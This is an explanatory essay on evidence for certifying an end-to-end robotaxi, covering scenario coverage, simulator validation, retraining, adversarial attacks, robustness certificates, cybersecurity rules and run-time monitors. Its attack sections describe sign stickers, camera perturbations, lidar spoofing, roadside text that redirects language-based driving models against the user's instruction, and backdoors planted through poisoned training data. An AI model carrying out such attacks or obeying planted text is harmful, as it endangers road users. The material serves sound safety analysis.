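California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred it on 11 November (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so crash counts would not include them. The regulator and the company can both be right, because Waymo's cars have a strong record on city streets but have also failed repeatedly in a situation that could kill a road worker.

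### Where scenarios come from

Engineers use scenario testing to look for such failures directly. A scenario describes a situation and how it develops, for example a car approaching a lane closure at 50 km/h while a worker steps backwards into the road. Engineers vary details such as the worker's speed and the spacing of the cones.

According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, UN Regulation 185 requires makers to document how they identify scenarios and to use data-driven, knowledge-driven and stochastic methods. The robotaxi's maker could extract near misses from driving logs and crash reports, ask experienced drivers and road crews what goes wrong, and use a program to combine conditions at random. The scenarios must include nominal, critical and failure situations.

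Each testing method leaves gaps. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) points out that sorting recorded traffic into a database doesn't solve the mileage problem, because the database still depends on the amount of driving recorded. Records that hold only images and vehicle paths may also omit whatever caused the system to misread its surroundings or the car to become unstable.

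The association derives its scenarios from physical causes. They cover disturbances from traffic, such as a car that cuts in, disturbances to perception, and disturbances to the car's motion through its body or tyres. The perception scenarios cover each sensor in turn. For example, raindrops can reflect a lidar's light, the road surface can reflect a radar signal along a second path, and bright light can overexpose a camera. The association then checks its list against accident data from Germany, Japan and the United States. This approach can reveal a hazard that no test car has encountered, if someone understands the physics behind it. It is less useful for finding a weakness that a model learned from its data, such as SMIRK's difficulty with construction workers.

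### What coverage means, and what Regulation 185 requires

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests include, and it depends heavily on how the maker counts those situations. Suppose the robotaxi's maker describes a crossing by five conditions (light, weather, type of pedestrian, speed and what blocks the view), with four values each. That gives 4^5, or 1,024, combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 tests can include every possible pair of values, such as a child in rain, but only 25% of the triples, such as a child in rain at night, and 1.6% of the complete combinations.

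The maker could truthfully report any of these three percentages. If the model fails only for children in rain at night, the test set that covers 100% of pairs has a one-in-four chance of including that combination. The maker should therefore test more thoroughly where conditions are likely to interact or where a failure would be severe.

Regulation 185 lets the maker choose how to measure test coverage but requires an explanation. According to the clauses quoted by Foretellix, the safety case must set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", including at the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD). Coverage can refer both to the scenarios the maker tested and to the competencies the car showed in them. For example, a thousand simulated crossings would provide little evidence of competence if the car never had to brake.

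The assessor then checks that the combined coverage from virtual, track and real-world tests is enough to support the claims in the safety case. The maker can fill a gap in one kind of test with another, so it need not wait for a child to run out on a real street at night. A mileage total alone would not satisfy the clauses, but real-world testing is one of the three required kinds. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, therefore goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation.

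The regulation does not define "reasonable" coverage by a number, so two authorities could again disagree. A combined total can also hide conditions that were tested only in simulation. If low sun on a wet road is one of them, the maker may be relying on the simulator where it is least accurate. A table showing which kinds of test cover each condition would let an assessor find such cases quickly. Even a full table would not account for someone choosing conditions to make the car fail.

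### When to trust a simulator

A simulator for a modular car can skip the sensors and send the planner a list of simulated objects. An end-to-end model has no input for such a list, so the simulator has to produce camera images, radar signals and lidar returns that affect the model as real ones would. The simulated road users also have to react realistically to the car, or the robotaxi might learn nothing about a cyclist who swerves when it brakes.

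An appendix to the EU guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues covers the credibility of simulation tools, including how the maker manages, describes, verifies and validates them. For the robotaxi, validation would include comparing simulated braking distances with track measurements. On 10 June 2026, shortly before the UN vote, a proposed change to the Global Technical Regulation added a duty to document each simulation tool's scope and identify its limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For example, if the maker validated its simulator only in dry daylight, the simulator's results for rain at night would need other evidence to support them.

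Sensors are harder to validate than brakes, because an image that looks right to a person may still affect the model differently. For example, Ghalan and colleagues tried to replace the fog in CARLA, the simulator also used for SimLingo, with a standard mathematical fog model. The two kinds of fog matched fairly well in the road area of the image, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. But their steering network reacted far more strongly to the mathematical fog, so they abandoned the replacement. Both fogs were artificial, and the gap between simulated and real fog could be larger.

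The robotaxi's maker should therefore compare the model's behaviour as well as the images. It could record real approaches to a crossing, rebuild them in the simulator, and run the model on both. If the model takes 0.45 seconds to start braking with the real recordings but 0.35 seconds in the simulator (invented figures), a simulated result of 0.42 seconds is too close to the half-second limit to count as a pass. The maker should also check the largest differences, because a simulator that is accurate on average may still reproduce dark clothing poorly.

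### Proving steering between tested conditions

Even an accurate simulator tests only the conditions someone selects. A model might steer well in clear air and in dense fog but badly in light fog. Ghalan and colleagues used formal verification, which mathematically proves claims about a whole set of inputs, to cover the range between such conditions. They trained two small steering networks for each of two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial. One network learned only from clear conditions, and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun.

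At 133 points along the arterial, they captured a clear image and a disturbed one from the same camera position. They blended the two with a strength s, where 0 is the clear image and 1 the full disturbance. They then used bound propagation, which passes the whole range of s through the network's layers, to calculate limits that the steering output cannot exceed. These limits can be wider than the output's true range but never narrower. They tightened the limits by dividing the range of s into 16 parts and calculating each separately.

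They then compared the average steering change along the road with a tolerance. At 20 miles per hour, the car had a margin of 67 centimetres on each side of its lane. A steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use up this margin if it lasted 1.85 seconds, a duration they had fitted to their highway drives. Testing ten strengths at each of the 133 points in every combination would require 10^133 tests, whereas the calculation took minutes on one graphics processor.

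On the highway, the calculation agreed with the simulated drives in all six cases with a disturbance. The results on the arterial road were more mixed. The network trained on clear images had an average steering change of 0.37 times the tolerance in low sun at full strength, but 1.87 times at 60% strength. In fog, the figures were 0.69 at full strength and 1.01 at 41%. If checked only at full strength, the network would have passed in both conditions, although it left its lane on every lap.

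Those failures occurred in laps driven in the full disturbance, where the calculated change was within the tolerance, so the calculation at that strength did not predict them. Ghalan and colleagues say the intermediate strengths explain the failures, but this doesn't follow, because they have not yet tested those strengths by driving.

Conversely, the arterial network trained on all conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the calculation could not certify it. The proof allowed the disturbance's strength to vary from point to point, and some patterns pushed the steering beyond the tolerance. In low sun the network was certified, although its largest deviation on the road was 2.19 feet, which used up the entire margin. This is possible because the proof measures how far a disturbance changes the steering, not how well the network steers in clear conditions.

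The guarantee therefore covers only the network's output for blended images, and further assumptions are needed to conclude that the car stays in its lane. A half-and-half blend may not look like a scene with half as much fog. The work did not cover traffic, braking or junctions, and the largest network had about 102,000 neurons of the kind the method bounds. The robotaxi's maker could not prove its whole model safe this way, but it could use the method on a small steering network to find suspicious intermediate conditions, then run those in the simulator.

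### How much evidence survives retraining

All the mileage calculations assume that the model stays the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from Waymo's past miles because its software and vehicles keep changing. Waymo's record is good evidence about how the company develops and releases software, but weaker evidence about a newly released version.

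Suppose the robotaxi's maker retrains its model every three months and each version drives 6.25 million miles. If nobody dies during those miles, the maker can be 95% confident only that the version's death rate is below 48 per 100 million miles, about 44 times the human rate. The maker could also count miles driven by earlier versions, but if each retraining halves the weight of all earlier miles, the weighted total never exceeds 12.5 million. For the total to reach 272 million, even after many years, each retraining could reduce the weight by no more than about 2.3%.

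Changes show up sooner in injuries, but sometimes still too late. If the model has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's current rate, the maker should expect about four in three months. To keep false alarms below 5%, it would have to wait for at least nine before raising an alarm. A new version with twice the injury rate would have only about a 46% chance of triggering the alarm before the next version replaced it.

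The maker therefore has to find most regressions before release, and it can reuse some kinds of evidence more safely than others.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Braking distance once the brakes are on | Still valid if the brakes, tyres and brake control are unchanged |
| List of scenarios and human crash benchmark | Still valid, with new scenarios for whatever the retraining was meant to fix |
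| Simulator validation | Valid for tyres and brakes, but the maker must repeat the comparison of real and simulated sensors |
| Simulated drives | The maker runs all of them again |
| Track tests | The maker repeats the cases with small margins and a random sample of the rest |
| Road miles | They count at a reduced weight that the maker has to justify |

The sensor comparison needs to be repeated for a new model, which may react to image details that didn't affect the old one. Simulated fog that was realistic enough for testing the old model may not be realistic enough for testing the new one.

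When the maker reruns its simulated drives after retraining, it should compare the two models case by case and examine every case that the old model passed and the new one failed. Suppose the old model failed 100 of 50,000 approaches to a crossing and the new one fails 80. The new model may have corrected 70 of the old failures and introduced 50 new ones. If most of the 50 involve wheelchair users, the retraining has shifted the danger to a different group, which the totals alone would not show.

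The new model can also run in the cars without controlling them while engineers compare its planned paths with what the old model did. This adds real sensor data at little risk, but it can't show how a cyclist would have responded to the new model's braking. To observe such responses, the maker could first release the model to 20 cars. In a month they would drive about 83,000 miles, over which average human drivers would have only 0.3 injury crashes. A small release can therefore catch frequent errors, such as stopping at every parked van, but covers too few miles to detect a moderate rise in injuries.

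The UN has not settled how much a maker can change a driving system before having to repeat its tests. In May 2026, its drafting group still listed system updates and thresholds among its open items, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A threshold based on the size of the change would be hard to apply to a learned model, because even a small addition to the training data can alter unrelated behaviour. A threshold based on how many test results change would be more informative, but its usefulness would depend on how well the tests cover the situations the cars meet.

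## Assessing adversarial attacks and the limits of robustness certificates

Scenario tests and road miles show how the robotaxi handles traffic, weather and chance events, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to what a model senses, made to cause a wrong output. An attacker can search for the situations that the tests left out.

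### Why small changes can mislead a model

A neural network adds up many weighted inputs, so tiny changes can have a large combined effect if they all push the same way. Suppose one unit adds up the 3,072 colour values of a 32 by 32 pixel image, each between 0 and 1 and multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Someone who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight by 0.03 and lower the others by the same amount, which increases the unit's output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the output by only about 0.017. A model could therefore pass thousands of tests with random camera noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

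The effect also occurs in real networks, which are more complicated. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an attacker can usually change how a network classifies an image by making changes too small for a person to notice. With a sticker, however, the attacker alters only a small part of the image but can change that part as much as they like.

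In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to an input affect the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs, or design the attack on a similar public model and hope it also works on the target.

### Altered signs and roadside patches

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make sign-recognition models miss stop signs. Their attack succeeded 63.5% of the time against the model they designed it on, but only 18.9% of the time against other models. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

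Attacks worked less often in later tests on ordinary cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks, including the 2018 one, using two public models to design each one. They then drove four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024 past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of the 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car, 28 never worked and two worked every time, both by hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' own transfer tests.

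Each combination had only three runs, at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park. An attack that works 60% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing all three, so one or two of the 28 may work occasionally, but it is very unlikely that most of them do.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be one reason for the failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if the testers had hidden it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there were ten such moments, and the attack had an independent 90% chance of working at each one, it would hide the sign only 35% of the time. But memory helps someone who puts up a fake sign, because one false detection is enough. A fake with an independent 10% chance of being detected as a real sign at each of the ten moments would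 succeed 65% of the time.

However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without memory resisted every attack on its stop-sign detection, and the car that missed stop signs had it.

Driving models that use language have done worse, though so far in simulation. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them with patterned adverts, or patches, beside simulated roads. A patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and one on a billboard was meant to make it turn into a concrete barrier. The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the patches.

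### Altered camera images

An attacker who can get into the car's electronics could change the camera image itself. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tests such attacks on four end-to-end planners using the NAVSIM driving benchmark. Each planner scores a fixed set of paths and follows the one with the highest score. If a safe path and a dangerous one have similar scores, a small change in the image can reverse their order and make the planner switch to the dangerous path.

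Bouzidi and colleagues changed each colour value in the front camera's image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. By their measure, the attack succeeded every time on all four planners, and 25.8% to 50.7% of scenarios had an at-fault collision, depending on the planner.

Two of the planners also had learned safety scores, such as the risk of a collision and whether the path stayed on the road. These scores didn't protect them, presumably because the scores came from the same altered image features as the rest of the plan. None of the four planners had a conventional geometric check on the chosen path, so the results could overstate the danger to a car that has one.

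### False lidar returns

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and an attacker can interfere by sending pulses of their own. Earlier experiments had worked only at close range, on targets moving at no more than 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that could aim at a moving car from 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the hypothetical robotaxi's top speed, their attack made objects disappear from the lidar data with at least 96% success until the car was 20 metres away. They also attacked a real car controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The system failed to detect an object the size of an SUV, and the car crashed into a mock car.

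The car's braking distance at 60 km/h was 20 metres, so a car that detected the object at that distance would have no time to react. Some newer lidars mark their pulses to tell them apart from others. A modified attack on these lidars succeeded 100% of the time only until the car was 40 metres away. A robotaxi that detected the object at that distance and took half a second to react would need about 28 metres to stop, so it could still avoid the crash.

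An attacker can also make the lidar report objects that are not there. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that it is hard to place a false object within five metres of a car that uses a modern lidar. A more practical attack creates a false vehicle further away and makes it appear to move. The driving software may then brake hard because it predicts that the false vehicle will cross the car's path.

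Some attacks need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used mirrors to add objects to a car's lidar data or remove them. False lidar returns can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in urban areas and proposed a defence that compares the estimate with readings from motion sensors, which a laser pointed at the lidar does not affect.

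### Text that a driving model follows

Anyone who puts up a sign can give instructions to a model that reads text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of language-based systems. The signs redirected the driving system DriveLM in up to 81.8% of simulated cases and a real robotic vehicle in at least 87% of cases.

Simple signs often failed as attacks. When people were crossing the street, DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign that read "Proceed", but it drove on when the same word was shown in different colours. Testing can't easily rule out this weakness, because a team could try dozens of signs without effect and miss the version that works.

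The maker can't train the model to ignore all text, because some text is important for safety. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a model that turned right because of an advert reading "TURN RIGHT", although its user had told it to drive ahead. In another scene, the model drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. The robotaxi's model would have to determine who put up a sign and whether it applies to the car, which is harder than reading it.

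A passenger's instructions can also make the car drive worse, even without malice. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models by changing the spelling, capitalization or word order of commands without changing their meaning. They made these changes at random, without searching for the most harmful version. In up to 72% of simulated drives, the car strayed further from the correct path than it did with clean commands, by more than a set threshold for a sustained period. Collisions also increased. Simple rules that cleaned up the text greatly reduced the problem. Faulty speech recognition could produce similar errors, so the robotaxi's maker should test for them even if it considers an attack unlikely.

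### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also slip altered examples into the training data before the car is built. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets world models, which predict the next frames of a driving video. The poisoned clips show an added rider in the first frames and an ordinary street without the rider in the later ones, so the model learns to leave that rider out of its predictions. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a hidden response in a vision-language model that stays inactive until the input contains a particular combination of graffiti and language.

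Ordinary testing is poor at finding such a flaw because the model behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger, and only the attacker knows the trigger. The robotaxi's maker would have a better chance of catching the flaw earlier, by recording where each clip came from and who could have changed it.

### Why an attacker undermines the statistics

These attacks create a general problem for certification, which follows from four premises:

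1. Test statistics estimate how often the car fails when situations arise at their natural rates.
2. An attacker chooses the situation.
3. An input that would naturally occur once in a billion encounters can therefore occur every time.
4. All 500 cars run the same model, so an input that fools one will probably fool the others.

Let f(x) be 1 if the car fails in situation x and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the natural probability of that situation. Road testing estimates the failure rate, which is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all situations. An attacker replaces p with their own distribution. If they can find and produce a single situation in which the car fails, they can set its probability to 1, which makes the failure rate 1 however small p(x) was.

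For example, suppose the robotaxis pass ten signs or crossings per mile, or 250 million a year. A pattern that occurs naturally at one in a billion of them would cause one error every four years, a rate too low for any feasible test to detect. If someone put that pattern up at a junction that the fleet passes 1,000 times a day, the error would happen 1,000 times a day until somebody removed the pattern or stopped the cars.

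Mileage is good evidence about ordinary driving, but no number of miles driven without an attack can establish an upper limit on the harm during one.

### How much the replies help

People can already sabotage roads for human drivers, by stealing a stop sign or dropping stones from a bridge, and we license drivers anyway, which is a good reason not to demand a car that no attack can harm. A fairer standard is that an attack should not make a robotaxi more dangerous than an attentive human driver in the same place. A stolen stop sign could mislead both, but a few stickers on the sign would hardly affect the human, so a robotaxi that missed the sign because of them would fail this standard. People also tend to notice and report a missing sign, whereas they have no reason to report an advert that misleads a robotaxi but just looks ugly to them.

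Another reply is that attacks need effort and access, and the experiments differ greatly in this respect.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered camera images, Bouzidi and colleagues | The model's weights and access to the camera feed | Driving benchmark |
| Stickers on signs, Wang and colleagues | A printer and a similar public model | Real cars at 5 mph |
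| Removal of objects from lidar data, Sato and colleagues | Specialised laser equipment, a straight, flat road and the height of the lidar | Real car at up to 60 km/h |
| Roadside adverts, Fernandez and colleagues | About 6,000 queries to a model and an advertising panel | Simulation |
| Misleading text, Burbano and colleagues | Queries to the model, knowledge of its standing instructions and a sign | Simulation and a real robotic vehicle |
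| Garbled commands, Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Access to the text of the command | Simulation |

Someone with access to the camera feed may be able to do worse things than alter pixels, so conventional computer security is the main defence against that kind of attacker. The attacks with signs and adverts are more worrying because they need no access to the car. Attackers do need a model to practise on, so keeping the robotaxi's weights secret makes these attacks harder. But the weights could leak, or the maker might build on a public model that attackers can study. A fleet is also a more rewarding target than a single car, because an attacker who finds one working pattern can use it on all 500 cars.

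The third reply is that a car sees each object many times, so later frames may correct an error. Zhang and colleagues support this for modular cars, finding that fooling one component often doesn't lead to harm. To cause harm, the error must survive comparison with other sensors, last for several frames and concern something close to the car.

Persistent attacks are more worrying. In the tests by Fernandez and colleagues, the models gave the wrong answer for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, taken half a second apart. Over those roughly three seconds, the robotaxi would travel 25 metres at 30 km/h, and a correct answer after that might come too late for someone on the crossing. The car's movement also changes the next image, so *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving, compares systems in simulations that respond to the car.

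Some evidence suggests that successful attacks are rare at present. Waymo's cars had few serious crashes in 271 million driverless miles, which include any sabotage people attempted. But this record could suddenly become misleading if someone published a pattern that fooled the cars. A safety case can therefore use the replies as assumptions about attackers, but the maker has to keep checking them because they can stop being true without any change in the car.

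### What network verification can prove

The maker could try to make the model itself more resistant to attacks. A common method is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model the correct response. Cohen and colleagues explain that this gives limited assurance because a failed attack afterwards shows only that the model resisted that attack. Stronger attacks have later broken many defences that looked successful.

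A robustness certificate is meant to cover every input in a defined set. Network verification is one way to obtain one. Engineers give a program the trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the output must have. For instance, the set could contain every image that differs from a photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each colour value, and the property could be that the network still reports a stop sign. The program proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

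Exact methods can in principle settle every case, but they become slow as networks grow. Conservative methods, such as the one in the steering study by Ghalan and colleagues, are faster but may fail to certify a network that is safe.

Researchers compare such programs in a yearly competition. In 2026, a program earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, a penalty that reflects how harmful a false proof would be. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* and say that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem". The benchmarks include image classifiers, but each question usually concerns a small region around particular inputs and has a time limit.

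Even a correct proof may not hold exactly in the car, because verification programs often reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. Under the competition's earlier rules, if one program proved a property and another reported a violation within the permitted tolerance, both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the limit can still change with the details of the computation. The robotaxi's maker would therefore need a safety margin, particularly if the chip in the car uses less precise numbers than the computer that ran the proof.

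The certificates also cover few of the images the cars will process. At an average of 20 miles per hour and ten frames a second, the fleet would process about 45 billion frames a year from each camera position. A proof about 10,000 test images covers only small regions around those images, and a new street scene will almost certainly lie outside those regions.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer.

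Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the right answer for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the most common answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is its Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With more than two classes, the formula also uses the runner-up's probability, but the same R is valid as long as p is no higher than the top class's true share.

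The proof uses the worst network that fits the observed p. That network divides all possible images with a flat boundary, and the attack moves the image straight towards that boundary. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the correct side, the original image lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. An attack shifts the noisy copies by the same amount as the image, so the majority changes only when the image itself reaches the boundary. The result can't be improved without knowing more about the network, because for any change larger than this distance, some network with the same p would give a wrong answer.

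With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. The table compares this R with two changes an attacker might make, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change the certificate covers | 0.5 × 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Every value in a 224 by 224 colour image changes by 8/255 | √(150,528) × 8/255 | 12.2 |
| Every value in a 32 by 32 colour patch changes by 0.5 | √(3,072) × 0.5 | 27.7 |

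The patch is about 24 times too large for the certificate to cover. If each value changed by 0.5, the certificate would cover changes to only five values, which is less than two full pixels. It also doesn't cover the change in the middle row, even though that change is as faint as the one Bouzidi and colleagues made to their camera images.

Raising σ or p wouldn't solve this. With p at 0.99, certifying against the patch would require σ of about 11.9, and that much noise would obscure an image whose values lie between 0 and 1. With σ still at 0.5, the network could be wrong on only about one in 10^669 noisy copies, a rate nobody could confirm by sampling.

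Smoothing also makes the network less accurate and slower. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer at a distance of 0.5 for 49% of images and at 3.0 for only 12%. The noise needed to certify at 3.0 reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%. Because p is an estimate, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the maker needs about 690 noisy copies with no errors. At ten frames a second, the network would have to run about 6,900 times a second for each camera.

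The distance used in a robustness certificate is a poor measure of what attackers do. Rain may change an image far more than a sticker does, and a misleading sign isn't a subtle change. A model could be certified to read "Proceed" correctly from every angle and still drive towards a pedestrian because of the sign.

### Why end-to-end models are harder to certify

For a sign classifier, the property to prove is simple: the output should stay "stop sign" for every image in the set. The robotaxi's model outputs a path, and a small change in that path may be harmless on an empty street but fatal beside a cyclist. To define the property for this model, engineers have to state where the cyclist is for every image in the set, so they again face the problem of the missing specification.

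A car may also lack the modular structure that blocks many attacks. The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers cars with separate modules for tracking, prediction and combining sensors, and explicitly leaves out end-to-end driving. A joint model may learn to compare its sensors, but it may also rely almost entirely on the camera. The maker can't assume that the model compares them, but can test this by altering one sensor's data at a time and measuring how far the path moves.

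A certificate for one image also does not cover a series of small errors that each move the car a little closer to the kerb and so change the next camera image. The certificate applies to one set of weights, so the maker has to repeat the work whenever it retrains the model. The maker could more easily certify a small part of the system, or check the final path with conventional code that does not depend on the same images.

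### What the cybersecurity rules require

Since robustness certificates cover so little, regulators rely mainly on risk management. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the maker to run a cyber security management system that covers a vehicle type from development until the last vehicle is off the road. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the maker must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test whether the protection works. The authority checks the documents and runs its own tests on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.

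After approval, the maker must keep watching for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. It must deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026. It does not apply in the United States.

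An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Most are conventional, such as intrusions into the company's servers, forged messages and tampering with software updates. The entries closest to the attacks described here are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The example given for manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The list includes neither adversarial images nor poisoned training data.

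The maker must also consider "any other relevant risk", so it can't ignore these attacks just because the list omits them. But the regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a maker could argue that a sticker on a road sign touches no component. An authority could reply that the sticker acts on the car through its camera. The dispute matters because ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, excludes deliberate attacks. An altered sign will go unassessed if the safety team leaves it to the security team and the security team considers it a perception problem.

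Some of the listed protections don't suit the problem. A car can check the digital signature on a software update, but a billboard has no signature to check. The annex's suggestion to compare data from different sources is more useful. If the robotaxi's map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera doesn't, the car can stop anyway.

Poisoned data fits the regulation better, because manufacturers must manage risks from their suppliers. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* says that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain the approval, so they must pass security requirements on to suppliers. For the robotaxi, those suppliers should include any company that records or labels training data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*, amendments under discussion in early 2026 would deal with vehicles built on another manufacturer's approved type,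 which could affect a robotaxi company that converts ordinary cars.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes the engineering work in more detail. Regulation 155 doesn't require the standard and mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what assessors should know. But GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN's interpretation document refers to it, and VicOne says it is widely used to meet the regulation. Under the standard, engineers identify what needs protection, describe how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and the feasibility of the attack. They then decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard prescribes no particular technology and sets no limit on how often an attack on a neural network may succeed.

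The formal assessment accounts for effort and access through the feasibility rating, which engineers can base on the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge and opportunity that an attack needs. The roadside laser would probably get a low rating because it needs unusual equipment, and a misleading sign would probably get a higher one. These ratings can quickly become outdated, because once experts publish a pattern that took them months to find, an attacker needs only a printer to use it. The manufacturer should therefore review the rating whenever a new attack appears.

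Retraining can also change the rating, because a patch that failed against the old model may work against the new one. The maker must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance with respect to cybersecurity, and the authority can then ask for more tests. For the robotaxi, those tests should be run by people who know how its defences work and can adapt their attacks to them. The maker should report the success rate of the most successful attack in each category, because an average over 30 attacks would hide two that always work.

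## Limiting a learned driver at run time

Testing and verification miss some of the model's mistakes, and attackers can search for the mistakes that remain. The robotaxi's maker can therefore add a run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the learned driver while the car is moving and can override it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using monitors alongside testing and verification because none of the three is enough alone.

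### A simple checker for a complex driver

The usual design is the simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can prove safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In the robotaxi, the learned model would output a path several times a second. The car would follow the path if it passed the monitor's checks. Otherwise, the safe controller would take over and, for example, brake in the lane. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the safe controller, which can be short, hand-written programs.

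The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough for the car to stop. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and braking at 4 m/s² needs 28 metres to stop, so a takeover 20 metres from an obstacle comes too late. Engineers calculate the region of conditions from which the safe controller can still prevent a crash, and the monitor switches before the car leaves it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that this certified region limits how freely the learned driver can drive. If the maker can prove safe stopping only up to 30 km/h, the monitor has to hold the model to that speed even on streets where it could safely drive faster. The alternative, a safety filter, keeps correcting the model's commands but can make the controls chatter, or switch rapidly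 back and forth.

Some recent designs replace parts of the simple checker with AI. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a rule-based verifier accepts or rejects an end-to-end model's proposals, but if it rejects them all, an AI agent plans the recovery. Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer, which the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls "AI-based", that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer may catch more problems than a few fixed rules would, but it is also harder to verify.

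### The safe following distance

The best-known set of rules for a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

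The first rule requires a distance from which the rear car can stop even if the front car brakes as hard as possible. Suppose the rear car has speed v_r and the front car v_f. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_r, while the front car brakes at b_f. The rear car travels

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r)

The first two terms are the distance covered during the response time, and the third is the braking distance from the higher speed the car has then reached. The front car travels v_f² / (2b_f) before it stops. The safe distance is the difference, or zero if the difference is negative:

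d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

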